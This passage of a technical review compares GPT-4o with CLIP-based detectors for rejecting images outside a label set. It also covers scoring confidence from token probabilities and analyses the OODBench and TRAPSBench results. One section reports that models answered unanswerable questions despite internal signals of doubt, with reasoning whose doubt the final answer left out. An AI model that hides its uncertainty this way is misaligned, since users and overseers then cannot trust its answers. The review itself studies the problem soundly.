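| ViT-B/32 | Maximum concept matching | 83.29 | 96.37 | 68.06 | 90.15 |
| ViT-B/32 | NegLabel | 83.50 | 97.35 | 70.65 | 93.66 |
| ViT-L/14 | Maximum concept matching | 87.20 | 97.21 | 73.28 | 91.45 |
| ViT-L/14 | TAG | 89.43 | 97.09 | 75.72 | 90.70 |
| ViT-L/14 | NegLabel | 88.81 | 98.13 | 77.89 | 94.77 |

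With each collection weighted equally, GPT-4o's published results average 86.7 on near outliers and 96.9 on far ones, compared with 81.8 and 90.9 for OpenCLIP. A larger CLIP model with the plain score therefore matches GPT-4o, and with TAG or NegLabel it is two to three points ahead on near outliers. Even the ViT-B/32 version of OpenAI's CLIP did much better on far outliers than the OpenCLIP model of the same size, so much of GPT-4o's lead in the original evaluation comes from the choice of baseline.

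These results are not quite a direct comparison, because Kim and colleagues used a sample of the benchmark and scored only GPT-4o's valid responses. CLIP might do slightly better on those same images, as OpenCLIP did.

With ReGuide, GPT-4o's average on near outliers rose to 94.7, well above every detector in the table, though on a smaller sample and with fewer valid responses.

Users who have labeled training images can also improve on CLIP alone. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues averaged the class probabilities from CLIP ViT-L/14, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, and a separate network trained on the listed classes. They used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the score. With 200 classes, this combination reached 91.87 on near outliers and 98.47 on far ones.

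### Contrastive detectors in 2026

Most recent contrastive results use all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the label set, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 200-class results. In the table above, going from 200 to 1,000 class names lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's near-outlier AUROC by 11 to 14 points on the same outliers.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) introduces a training-free detector that compares images with carefully chosen outlier texts. With 1,000 classes, it reached an AUROC of 84.16 on NINCO, 93.69 on OpenImage-O and 96.74 on Textures. GPT-4o scored much higher on NINCO, at 92.08, but it had to check only 200 class names.

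The same contrastive detector, from 2026, can be compared more closely with GPT-4o on CIFAR10, where both had the same ten classes. On the near outliers from CIFAR100, its AUROC was 91.81, about the same as OpenCLIP's in the earlier evaluation and five points below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's result again covers only its valid responses.

MM-Log, the method introduced in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, trains on a small number of labeled photographs from each class. It keeps the original image and text vectors from CLIP, $\mathbf{z}_0$ and $\mathbf{t}_0$, and adds versions adapted to the listed classes, $\mathbf{z}_a$ and $\mathbf{t}_a$. The similarity for each class is the sum of all four pairings:

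$$S=(\mathbf{z}_0+\mathbf{z}_a)^\top(\mathbf{t}_0+\mathbf{t}_a)$$

The idea is that an outlier may resemble a listed class in the adapted vectors because of some accidental feature, but is less likely to do so in the original vectors too. On three harder outlier collections, the average AUROC was 82.2 with the original vectors alone, 80.9 with the adapted vectors alone, and 89.1 with all four pairings together.

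That average isn't directly comparable with the near-outlier results above because it includes OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD classifies as a far-outlier dataset and on which MM-Log scored 96.07. On NINCO, MM-Log's AUROC was 83.39, slightly below the training-free detector's. At a threshold that kept 95% of listed images, MM-Log accepted 59% of the NINCO outliers.

### Where similarity scores fail

CLIP-based detectors do well on the usual benchmarks, but their results vary widely between tasks. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them. In the table below, "common" outliers come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and "hard" ones from SSB-Hard and NINCO. ImageNet-X splits closely related ImageNet classes between the label set and the outliers, so "dalmatian" might be a label and "Great Pyrenees" an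 outlier. The last two columns cover camera-trap photos of animals and satellite images of buildings or land. All values are AUROC.

| Method | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | Camera traps | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 | 78.74 | 53.73 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 | 61.60 | 55.89 |
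| CoOp (trained on a few images) | 92.38 | 67.54 | 76.63 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
| NegPrompt (trained on a few images) | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 | 57.62 | 56.33 |

No method was best on every test. NegLabel did best on common outliers but did worse than plain concept matching on ImageNet-X. NegPrompt was best on ImageNet-X but the worst of the nine methods on camera-trap images. Every detector was close to chance on satellite images.

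CLIP also classified these specialized images badly. Without further training, it named the right class for 8–15% of the listed camera-trap images and 20–23% of the satellite images. Training with CoOp raised accuracy on one set of camera-trap images from 8% to 41%, but detection got worse, with AUROC falling from 76.42 to 71.35.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors that use outlier words. When they used CLIP ViT-B/32 with satellite image categories as labels, NegLabel scored 57.81 on near outliers, compared with 66.26 for maximum concept matching. A detector that does well on ImageNet may therefore be a poor choice for another field.

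Like generative models, contrastive models accept wrong names when the right one is missing. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six contrastive models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified each photograph once with all 1,000 names and once with the correct name removed, then set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round. Even with the best confidence measure tested for each model, only 46–58% of the accepted answers were correct. When the threshold was strict enough that 95% of accepted answers were correct, it kept no more than 11% of the correct answers from the first round. Half of the tests had no right answer by design, so users with fewer unfamiliar images would see fewer errors.

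Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more class names made both classification and rejection worse, even though listing every conceivable class would in theory leave no outliers.

The results also depend on wording. Lee and colleagues replaced the prompts for listed classes with synonyms and paraphrases. AUROC tended to be lower when the new text vectors were further from the originals, with a correlation of about −0.42. When the listed classes were pet breeds, adding "a photo of a pet" to the texts that represent outliers made detection much worse, because the phrase also fits every image of a listed class.

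The best CLIP-style model depends on the outliers. In tests by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 ImageNet classes, Google's ALIGN scored higher than CLIP ViT-L/14 on iNaturalist (98.95 versus 96.34) but lower on Textures (82.12 versus 88.21).

### A test that would settle it

A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same label set and the same images, including near and far outliers from more than one field. It could also, as Miller and colleagues did, show each image whose label is on the list a second time with that label removed. Any difference between the two answers would then come from the list, since the image is the same.

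Checking the labels should come first, because label errors don't affect all models equally. Kisel and colleagues identified 1,894 images whose single correct label differed from the original. GPT-4o named the correct class for 38.3% of them, SigLIP 2 for 33.9% and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, for 26.8%. A benchmark that keeps the original labels marks those correct answers wrong, and GPT-4o gave the most of them.

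A fair comparison would test a large contrastive model with several scoring methods, including plain concept matching and one that uses outlier texts. Researchers should choose the method and wording using images outside the test set, because choosing whichever scores best on the test set would overstate its performance. They should vary the prompts for generative models to the same extent, and test those models with and without proposed names. They should also include current generative models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

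Both models also need the same information for setting a threshold. If CLIP may use a collection of unlabeled images, researchers could use the same collection to choose among prompts for the generative model. Where a model only answers with a name or "unknown", they can match acceptance rates instead. If GPT-4o accepts 93% of images from the listed classes, for example, they would set CLIP's threshold to accept 93% too, then compare how many outliers each model accepts. This comparison needs no confidence score from GPT-4o and doesn't reward CLIP for ranking images more finely.

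An evaluation should count every image, report refusals and unreadable answers separately, and handle them by a rule fixed in advance. It also needs a large enough sample, because small differences between models may be due to chance. An acceptance rate of 95% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points with 400 listed images and about 0.5 with 2,200.

Finally, the results should include the time and money spent per thousand images, including any second request. VLM-OpenXpert processed 4,375 Office-Home photographs in about 20 seconds on one graphics processor, and nearly all of that time went to computing CLIP's image vectors. Li and colleagues don't report equivalent figures for GPT-4o. A generative model that rejects a few more near outliers could be worth a much higher price to some users, but they need to know both the improvement and the price to decide.

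## Reading confidence from internal probabilities instead of words

In Kim and colleagues' study, models mostly wrote confidences of 0 or 100, and GPT-4o sometimes gave only a class name or "unknown", with no number. The token probabilities behind such answers are much finer-grained, and a program that can read them can score an image without asking the model for a rating.

### From "yes" to a score

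The simplest method is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows any of the listed classes, with an instruction to answer in one word. The program reads the probabilities at the point where the answer begins. Several tokens can mean yes, because "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a leading space are separate entries in the vocabulary. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the spellings of each answer and takes the share that goes to yes:

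$$S(x)=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

In the invented example below, the list includes bald eagles but not golden eagles.

| Image | "Yes" | "yes" | "No" | "no" | All other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald eagle (listed) | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.91/0.94 = 0.97 |
| Golden eagle (outlier) | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.52/0.90 = 0.58 |

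"Yes" is the most likely token for both images, so both get the same written answer. But a confidence threshold of 0.90 accepts the bald eagle and rejects the golden eagle.

Adding up the spellings can change the result. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.02, the most likely single token is "No", but the score is 0.55. Dividing by the sum matters when the model might start its answer with another word. An image with 0.40 on yes, 0.02 on no and the rest on "The" scores 0.95, although its raw probability of yes is lower than the golden eagle's.

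*Seeing without Looking* (2026) instead uses the difference $\Delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$. If both methods use the same probabilities, the score above equals $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so they rank images identically and give the same AUROC. $\Delta$ works better in practice for very confident answers because it doesn't round to exactly 1.

The labels can be other words or letters, as long as each is a single token. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses U for unsafe and S for safe, after checking that every model tested encodes each letter as one token. Class names are harder to score this way. "Great white shark" and "great grey owl" may begin with the same token, so that token's probability can't be used to distinguish them.

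Multiple-choice letters avoid that problem. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compute a softmax over the option letters or numbers and also ask the model to state its confidence in each option. They found that the two often disagree, with a model stating high confidence in an option to which it gave a low token probability. Combining both confidences with their agreement and two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities are improved calibration and the detection of wrong answers. Fitting the weights for this combination requires a set of questions with known answers. The method estimates whether the chosen option is right, but not whether the options include the right answer.

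### Which models allow it

Anyone running an open model can read all its token probabilities, but the company behind a closed model decides whether to return any, and how many. Dang and colleagues describe these probabilities as readily available through standard APIs and used them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but a method that relies on them may not work with another company's models.

A partial list of probabilities can also distort the score. The chest X-ray study used the five most likely tokens, and every answered question had at least one form of "yes" or "no" among them, except with DeepSeek-R1-7B. If the five include a form of "yes" but none of "no", the formula gives exactly 1. Many confident answers could then get the same score, which would bring back some of the coarseness this method is meant to avoid.

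DeepSeek-R1-7B poses another difficulty because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its first token is part of the reasoning. A program can look for the later token that gives the verdict, but by then the long reasoning may already have committed the model to one answer.

### Training a classifier on the first token

The probabilities of yes and no are two of the many thousands that a model computes for its first token. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used all of them. For each image and question, they took the first token's logits (32,000 in LLaVA), the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each logit, to predict whether the model should answer the question.

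The researchers tested seven models on three tasks. In VizWiz, blind people took photographs and asked spoken questions about them, some of which can't be answered from the photograph. MM-SafetyBench contains requests meant to draw out harmful content, and the researchers added safe ones for comparison. The third task, modeled on MAD-Bench, uses questions with false premises, such as what three cats are doing when the picture shows two.

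The table gives AUROC as a percentage for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. "Asked directly" means that the model was asked whether the question was answerable, harmful or consistent with the image, and the score came from the probability of an answer token. The last column is for a probe trained on the image and text vectors from CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses.

| Task | Asked directly | Probe on first-token logits | Probe on CLIP vectors |
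|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions (VizWiz) | 75.46 | 90.23 | 86.19 |
| Harmful requests | 44.02 | 96.69 | 95.29 |
| False premises | 91.25 | 96.91 | 91.21 |

The prompt also had little effect on the probe's performance. On VizWiz, its AUROC stayed between 89.9 and 90.3 whether the prompt asked directly, hinted that the question might be unanswerable, or gave only the question.

The CLIP results make the gains less impressive. On VizWiz, a probe given only the photograph scored 80.03, and one given only the question scored 71.64. On harmful requests, the text alone gave 95.76. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the datasets are biased, since harmful prompts contain telltale phrases and the pictures tend to be darker. The probe may therefore have partly learned how unanswerable or harmful examples usually look in these datasets. On false premises, where the image and the question have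 to be compared, CLIP's image vectors alone were no better than chance, and LLaVA's logits had a clearer advantage over CLIP.

Hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer of the model to the next, contained similar information. Probes on them became useful after about ten layers. Probes on the middle layers matched or beat the logit probe, while those on the last few layers were slightly worse. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, but the logit probe worked almost as well with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant for each input. It did much worse with plain probabilities. The log-probability version still needs values for the whole vocabulary, so an API that returns only the top five tokens isn't enough.

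Probes on the second and third tokens also did worse than a probe on the first. The researchers suggest that the model becomes more confident in its own answer as it writes. This is a reason to read the probability before any explanation begins.

Two further tests are closer to deciding whether an image shows something on a list. In the first, the model must say whether a named object is in the picture. When the absent objects were ones that often appear with those in the picture, LLaVA's accuracy was 83.67%. A probe trained on questions about 1,000 images raised it to 85.33%, but one trained on 100 images lowered it to 82.77%. The second test is ordinary ImageNet classification. A linear classifier trained on first-token logits from 16 photographs per class raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 55.10% to 73.71%, still below the 76.20% that CLIP reached with no further training. Every photograph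 in that test belonged to a listed class, so the result doesn't show whether the logits help to reject outliers.

The VizWiz probe learned from 20,523 labeled examples, while the direct question needed none, so the gain from 75 to 90 is that of a supervised method over an unsupervised one. In their survey, Miyai and colleagues define zero-shot outlier detection as using no images of the listed classes, in training or in use. By that definition, a probe trained on photographs of the 200 listed ImageNet classes is not zero-shot, and the fair comparison is with trained classifiers such as AugMix+ASH. A probe trained only on unrelated images would still be zero-shot, but it would have to work on classes it had never seen.

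### How well first-token scores work on retinal photographs

In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests without a probe. They asked six generative models whether photographs of the retina, drawn from ten collections from several countries, showed diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy serious enough to refer, or glaucoma. They scored each photograph by the probability the model gave to "yes" as its first token. The table gives averages over the three questions, with AUROC as a percentage and ECE multiplied by 100. The last three rows are contrastive models, compared by similarity or through a trained probe.

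| Type of model | Scoring method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General generative models | First-token probability | 65.8 | 38.8 |
| Medical generative models | First-token probability | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| General contrastive models | Similarity | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| Eye-specific contrastive models | Similarity | 64.7 | 24.0 |
| General contrastive models | Trained probe | 82.9 | 20.1 |

Without task-specific training, generative models ranked the photographs better than contrastive models did. Medical training mattered more than size. Gemma-3-27B had an AUROC of 64.8 and an ECE of 57, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model of the same size, had an AUROC of 77.7 and an ECE of 19. The smaller MedGemma models did no worse than the large one.

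Unlike in Kim and colleagues' study, ECE here compares the probability of yes with the share of eyes that have the disease, so a value of 38.8 means that general models' probabilities were far from the true rates. Reading a probability from the model instead of asking for a number therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Calibration can also improve with little gain in ranking. Fine-tuning the models on one collection lowered ECE on new photographs from that collection by 4.0 points but raised AUROC by only 0.4.

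One-word answers were easy to read. Only 42 of the 58,332 responses that Restrepo and colleagues checked lacked a usable yes or no, a failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o when asked for 201 ratings. Adding an expert role to the prompt or moving the answer instruction changed AUROC by no more than 2.0 points. Neither change altered the wording of the medical question, so describing the disease differently might have had a larger effect.

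The scoring rule was cruder than the formula at the start of this section. It took the largest probability among the spellings of yes, without adding the others or dividing by yes plus no. This was a problem for LLaVA-NeXT, which often wrote a space before its answer. If nearly all the probability goes to the space, every photograph scores close to zero, and ECE is the share of eyes with the disease. On one glaucoma collection, LLaVA-NeXT had an ECE of 10 even though its AUROC was 44, worse than guessing. The published figures for this model also conflict, because one table gives an average ECE of 67 but lists no value above 65 for any of the ten collections.

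*FOCUS* calls a collection of images "out-of-distribution" if it comes from a different source than the one used for fine-tuning. The change is in camera, population or labeling, not in class. All the images are retinal photographs and each question names one condition, so the paper doesn't test outliers relative to a label set.

### A probability read after the explanation

*LogicQA* (Kwon, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses answer probabilities to find faulty products. Its main dataset includes breakfast boxes that should contain two tangerines and a nectarine, and bags that should hold a set number of screws. A generative model first describes three normal images and turns the descriptions into a checklist of questions. It then answers five versions of each question about a new image and takes the majority answer. A single "no" among these majority answers marks the image as faulty.

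To get a continuous score, the program takes the highest probability among the answers that agree with the majority on each checklist item, then takes the median across the checklist. The score is that median for a faulty image and one minus the median for a normal one. With GPT-4o, the method reached an average AUROC of 87.6 on the product images, compared with 86.0 for an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model.

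The formula doesn't measure how sure the model is of the fault. Suppose four questions get "yes" with a probability of 0.99 and one gets "no" with 0.60. The image counts as faulty because of the "no", but its score is the median, 0.99, and a more certain "no" wouldn't change it. As long as the medians stay above 0.5, every image marked faulty ranks above every image marked normal, so much of the AUROC comes from the verdicts.

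Kwon and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers tend to have low probabilities. They used 50 normal images of each product, for which the correct answer is always "yes". For some products, the probabilities of the wrong "no" answers were spread more widely, while those of "yes" stayed high. They plotted these probabilities but didn't measure how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the test included no faulty images, for which "no" would be right, it can't show whether the model assigns lower probabilities to wrong answers or to "no" answers in general.

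Following the prompt, the model described the image and reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, so these are probabilities of a conclusion it had already argued for. The task isn't zero-shot, since it uses normal images to write the checklist and, for the product dataset, to discard unreliable questions. The faulty products also aren't outliers in this report's sense, because a defect such as a tangerine missing from a breakfast box doesn't change what kind of object the image shows.

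### Missing evidence that models detect but don't report

The method works only if the model's internal probabilities distinguish cases that its words don't. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes, in which only one version of each pair has an answer. In half the pairs, the unanswerable version has a wall that hides the outcome or a video that stops too early, for example before tumbling dice come to rest. In the other half, both versions use the same video, but one asks a question that has no answer, such as one about a ball in a color that doesn't appear.

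Their metric, PECS, takes the share of unanswerable scenes on which the model declines to answer, subtracts the share of answerable scenes on which it declines, and multiplies the result by its accuracy on answerable scenes. A model with 70% accuracy that declines on 40% of unanswerable scenes and 5% of answerable ones scores 0.70 × 0.35, or about 0.25. As with dual accuracy, a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

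The table shows six of the 16 models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Unanswerable scenes declined, ordinary prompt | Declined, told they could | PECS, ordinary prompt | PECS, told they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 34% | 63% | 0.199 | 0.376 |
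| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29% | 74% | 0.180 | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.126 | 0.447 |

No model scored above 0.292 with the ordinary prompt. The large improvement from one instruction suggests that the models could often detect the problem but answered anyway.

Pramono and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable scenes in one part of the benchmark, then tested them on another. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on which two parts were used. The best result fell only to 0.87 when the unanswerable scenes were limited to those the model had answered confidently, so the signal was present even when the written answer showed no doubt. Steering the model along this signal also changed how often it declined to answer.

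These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer for each test. At the low end of the range, a probe trained on one kind of missing evidence did little better than chance on another, so a user couldn't assume it would work on unfamiliar animals.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Thinking raised the share of unanswerable scenes that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined from 34% to 49%, but Qwen3-VL Think declined fewer than the version without thinking. In 24% of the examined cases where Qwen3-VL Think answered a question it should have declined, its reasoning contained doubt that its final answer left out. This rate of doubt was higher than in the other thinking models. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded committed answers without penalizing guesses. With the instruction to decline, the two Qwen3-VL models scored almost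 the same. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning made almost no difference to its PECS.

*TRAPSBench* tests whether a video contains enough evidence to answer a question. An outlier, such as a sharp photograph of a caracal, may contain all the evidence needed, so a signal that detects missing evidence might not flag it.

### No direct test on outlier benchmarks

None of these studies gave a model a list of classes and used first-token probabilities to separate images of those classes from outliers. A non-exhaustive search found no such test on ImageNet200 or a similar benchmark. The closest evidence comes from Hasanov and colleagues, who applied a threshold on average token probability to multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed.

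A test could ask about the whole list of classes at once or about each class separately. With separate questions, the program could use the highest probability of "yes" as the score, and a photo of a bald eagle perched on a school bus could get a high probability for both classes. Separate questions would cost more, however. At about 300 tokens per question, including the image, 200 questions would cost around 7.5 cents at the GPT-4o price Kim and colleagues list, compared with 1.7 cents for one prompt requesting 201 ratings. Zhao and colleagues matched images to captions with one question per pair and found it so slow that they had to use a small sample.

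Scoring images by token probabilities instead of written verdicts could raise or lower InternVL2-26B's AUROC of 63. Its written verdicts accepted about 99% of listed images and 73% of outliers, so the two images tied, both accepted, in 73% of all pairs of a listed image and an outlier. Token probabilities would break those ties. If the verdicts stayed the same, AUROC could rise to 99 if every accepted outlier had a lower probability than every accepted listed image, or fall to 27 if every accepted outlier had a higher one. InternVL2-26B is an open model and the benchmark images are public, so researchers could measure the actual change.

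## Familiar objects in unfamiliar form

Under the label-set definition, a photograph of a skateboard is familiar whenever "skateboard" is on the list, even if the skateboard is made of cake. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) reject this definition in their benchmark, *OODBench*. They argue that outsiders usually can't know which classes a vision-language model was trained on, and that a collection of rare classes would reveal little about real use. They assume that models were trained on the common classes, and they look for unusual instances of them.

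*OODBench* classifies each pair of an image and a category as familiar or unfamiliar. A pair is unfamiliar if the object is marginal to the scene and unrelated to its main subject, or if the object looks unlike its usual form. A photograph of a family in a living room could be familiar when paired with "person" and unfamiliar when paired with "book".

When an image shows an unusual instance of a known class, the usual name is still right and the model should not reject it, whereas it should reject every name on the list when the image shows an unlisted class. A model that became more inclined to answer "no" would therefore improve on outliers and get worse on *OODBench*.

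Distorting ordinary photographs is an easier way to make familiar objects look strange, but it no longer works well. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed images, so most of the distortions in older tests aren't new to models trained on those collections. *VLM-RobustBench* tested 15 models on images with 49 kinds of alteration and found that how bad an alteration looks to a person only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model. Lin and colleagues used other models to choose the difficult cases.

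### How a pair gets selected

The images come from four public datasets with labeled objects. COCO covers 80 everyday categories, and LVIS has more specific ones. nuScenes and Cityscapes contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars. CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that can score image-text matches, rate each image against every category in its dataset.

Lin and colleagues test one object at a time and leave the other objects in the image out of the softmax, which avoids the competition that lowered the score of the eagle on the school bus. Suppose, with invented scores, that a photograph shows a dog and a book, and CLIP gives "dog" 25, "book" 22 and the absent "laptop" 20. In a softmax over all three at a temperature of 1, "book" gets 0.047. With "dog" removed, it gets 0.88.

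Each of the two scoring models flags a pair if a category absent from the image scores higher than the object, or if the object's share is below 0.05. In the example, the book would have been flagged only because "dog" scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models form the hard set, and pairs flagged by just one form the simple set. People then check a sample of the pairs.

The benchmark has two questions about each pair: whether the image contains the object, and whether it does not. The right answers are opposite, so a model that always answers "yes" or always "no" scores 50%. Random sampling limits the benchmark to about 22,000 questions in the simple set and 18,000 in the hard set.

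For comparison, the researchers built an ordinary set by matching images and categories at random and dropping the flagged pairs. This set may differ from the simple and hard sets in more than familiarity, because some of its images may not contain an object from the matched category, while images in the other two sets always do.

### Results for ten models

The table gives accuracy on the three sets and error rates for the two questions on the hard set. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. Recall is the share of right answers when "yes" is correct, so the share when "no" is correct is twice the accuracy minus the recall. The paper's main table swaps recall and precision for DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and the figures below correct this.

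| Model | Ordinary | Simple | Hard | Hard, wrong on "contain" | Hard, wrong on "not contain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 50.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 29.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 29.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 38.8% |
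| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 58.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 69.6% | 9.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 48.2% | 33.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 40.1% |

Every model did much worse on the hard set than on the ordinary one, even though the objects belong to known classes. GPT-4o answered that the object was absent in 29% of hard pairs, whereas on the ordinary set it was wrong only 4.3% of the time when the right answer was "yes". DeepSeek-VL2 answered that the object was absent in 70% of hard pairs. A label-set test can miss this weakness because it typically gives each photograph one label and doesn't check for other objects, such as a book in the background.

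Lin and colleagues report that accuracy falls from the ordinary set to the simple set and again to the hard set for all models. This holds for Qwen2.5-VL within each of the four datasets, but its combined score is higher on the hard set than on the simple set because LVIS, its worst dataset, makes up 27% of the simple questions and only 13% of the hard ones.

GPT-4o's accuracy on hard pairs differed greatly between datasets. On nuScenes, it fell from 86.72% on ordinary pairs to 58.92% on hard ones, and the model said the object was absent in 35% of the hard pairs. On hard pairs from Cityscapes, the other driving dataset, it still scored 81.28%. On the full set of hard COCO pairs, GPT-4o scored 66.5% in one test and 73.7% in another, which the researchers attribute mainly to different versions of the model.

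On LVIS, all ten models scored below 50% on the hard set, with GPT-4o at 41.69%. A score below 50% means that a model got both questions about an object wrong more often than it got both right, so it was consistently answering as if the object weren't there, which guessing can't explain. Either the objects are very hard to see or some labels are doubtful. In one published example, the object is a pair of sunglasses in a baseball photograph. Gemini detected eyewear on one player but couldn't distinguish whether it was sunglasses or protective glasses.

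The researchers also tested counting objects and comparing the numbers of two kinds. GPT-4o counted correctly in 48.3% of ordinary cases and 36.0% of hard ones. Because counting was unreliable even in ordinary cases, these results are weaker evidence about unfamiliarity than the answers to questions about presence.

### Missed objects and misread questions

Because the object in question is always present in the hard set, the set can't measure how often models report absent objects, which is the error closest to false acceptance. A wrong "yes" means the model agreed that the image did *not* contain the object. The model may have missed the object or misread the negation.

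The scoring adds to the confusion because a program checks each reply only for "yes" or "no." When asked whether a photograph did not contain a book, GPT-4o replied, "No, the image does not contain a book." The program marks this correct, even though GPT-4o denied that the book was there.

The plain question better measures whether a model found the object, and using it can reverse a conclusion. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL's 2B version had higher accuracy than the 7B version on hard pairs from three of the four datasets, and conclude that larger models aren't consistently better at handling unfamiliar instances. On the plain question, however, the 7B version found more objects in all four datasets (68.8% versus 63.1% on COCO). The 2B version made up for this in accuracy by answering "no" to 98% of the negated questions.

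### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the hard set, accuracy rose by about ten points for Gemini and InternVL2 and by nearly nine for InternVL2.5. It hardly changed for LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and fell by roughly 1.5 to 5 points for the other four models, including GPT-4o. On the ordinary set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1% and LLaVA-NeXT's from 84.8% to 65.0%.

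Separating the errors shows where these changes came from.

| Model and set | Wrong when "yes" was right | Wrong when "no" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, hard | 34.1% → 34.9% | 38.8% → 18.2% |
| InternVL2-8B, hard | 48.2% → 51.7% | 33.8% → 9.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, hard | 42.9% → 42.6% | 40.1% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 4.3% → 7.1% | 11.8% → 36.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, ordinary | 15.7% → 15.3% | 14.7% → 54.8% |

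Nearly all of the gain in the three models that improved came from the negated question, and they didn't find more objects. Some of that gain is doubtful. With reasoning, InternVL2 answered "no" to the plain question for 51.7% of hard pairs and to the negated question for 90.2%, so it must have answered "no" to both for at least 41.9%. Those two answers contradict each other but still earn half marks.

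The large losses on the ordinary set may also come more from wording than from vision. When GPT-4o reasoned about whether the baseball photograph did not contain sunglasses, it replied that yes, the image contained sunglasses. It had found the object, but a program looking for "no" would mark the answer wrong. Lin and colleagues argue that these failures differ from hallucinations because step-by-step reasoning is known to reduce hallucinations and often didn't help here. That argument is weak if much of the change comes from how models phrase answers to negated questions.

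### Unfamiliar, or just hard to see?

A pair enters the hard set because CLIP and BLIP-2 failed on it. Both may fail because an object is tiny, half hidden or blurred, and the set's definition favors objects in the background. A generative model could miss a book, as a person might, because the book covers very few pixels. Lin and colleagues don't report results by object size, but the datasets record where each object is, so researchers could enlarge that part of the image and test the model again. If the model then recognized the object, its small size in the original photograph would be the more likely cause of the failure. If the model still didn't recognize a cake-shaped skateboard, that would be better evidence that the unfamiliar form was the cause.

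The number of scoring models raises a related concern. Lin and colleagues tried one to four and used two in the benchmark, because two gave the lowest accuracy for most of the generative models they tested. They took the low accuracy as a sign that two scoring models came closest to what is unfamiliar to generative models. This follows only if the hardest selection is also the most unfamiliar, which is the point in question.

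Their main reply is a statistical comparison with "hard samples", COCO objects that an object detector, YOLOv8, had found but was unsure how to classify. They tested nine models on these samples. Losses relative to the ordinary set varied more between models on the hard samples than on *OODBench* (p = 0.023). The two sets of losses had a correlation of −0.65, although with nine models this narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO pairs (4.1%, not the 0.0406% printed in the paper) were also among the detector's hard samples.

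These results show that *OODBench* differs from one detector's list of doubtful cases. They don't rule out poor visibility, because the list omits any object the detector missed completely, and those objects may be the smallest and best hidden.

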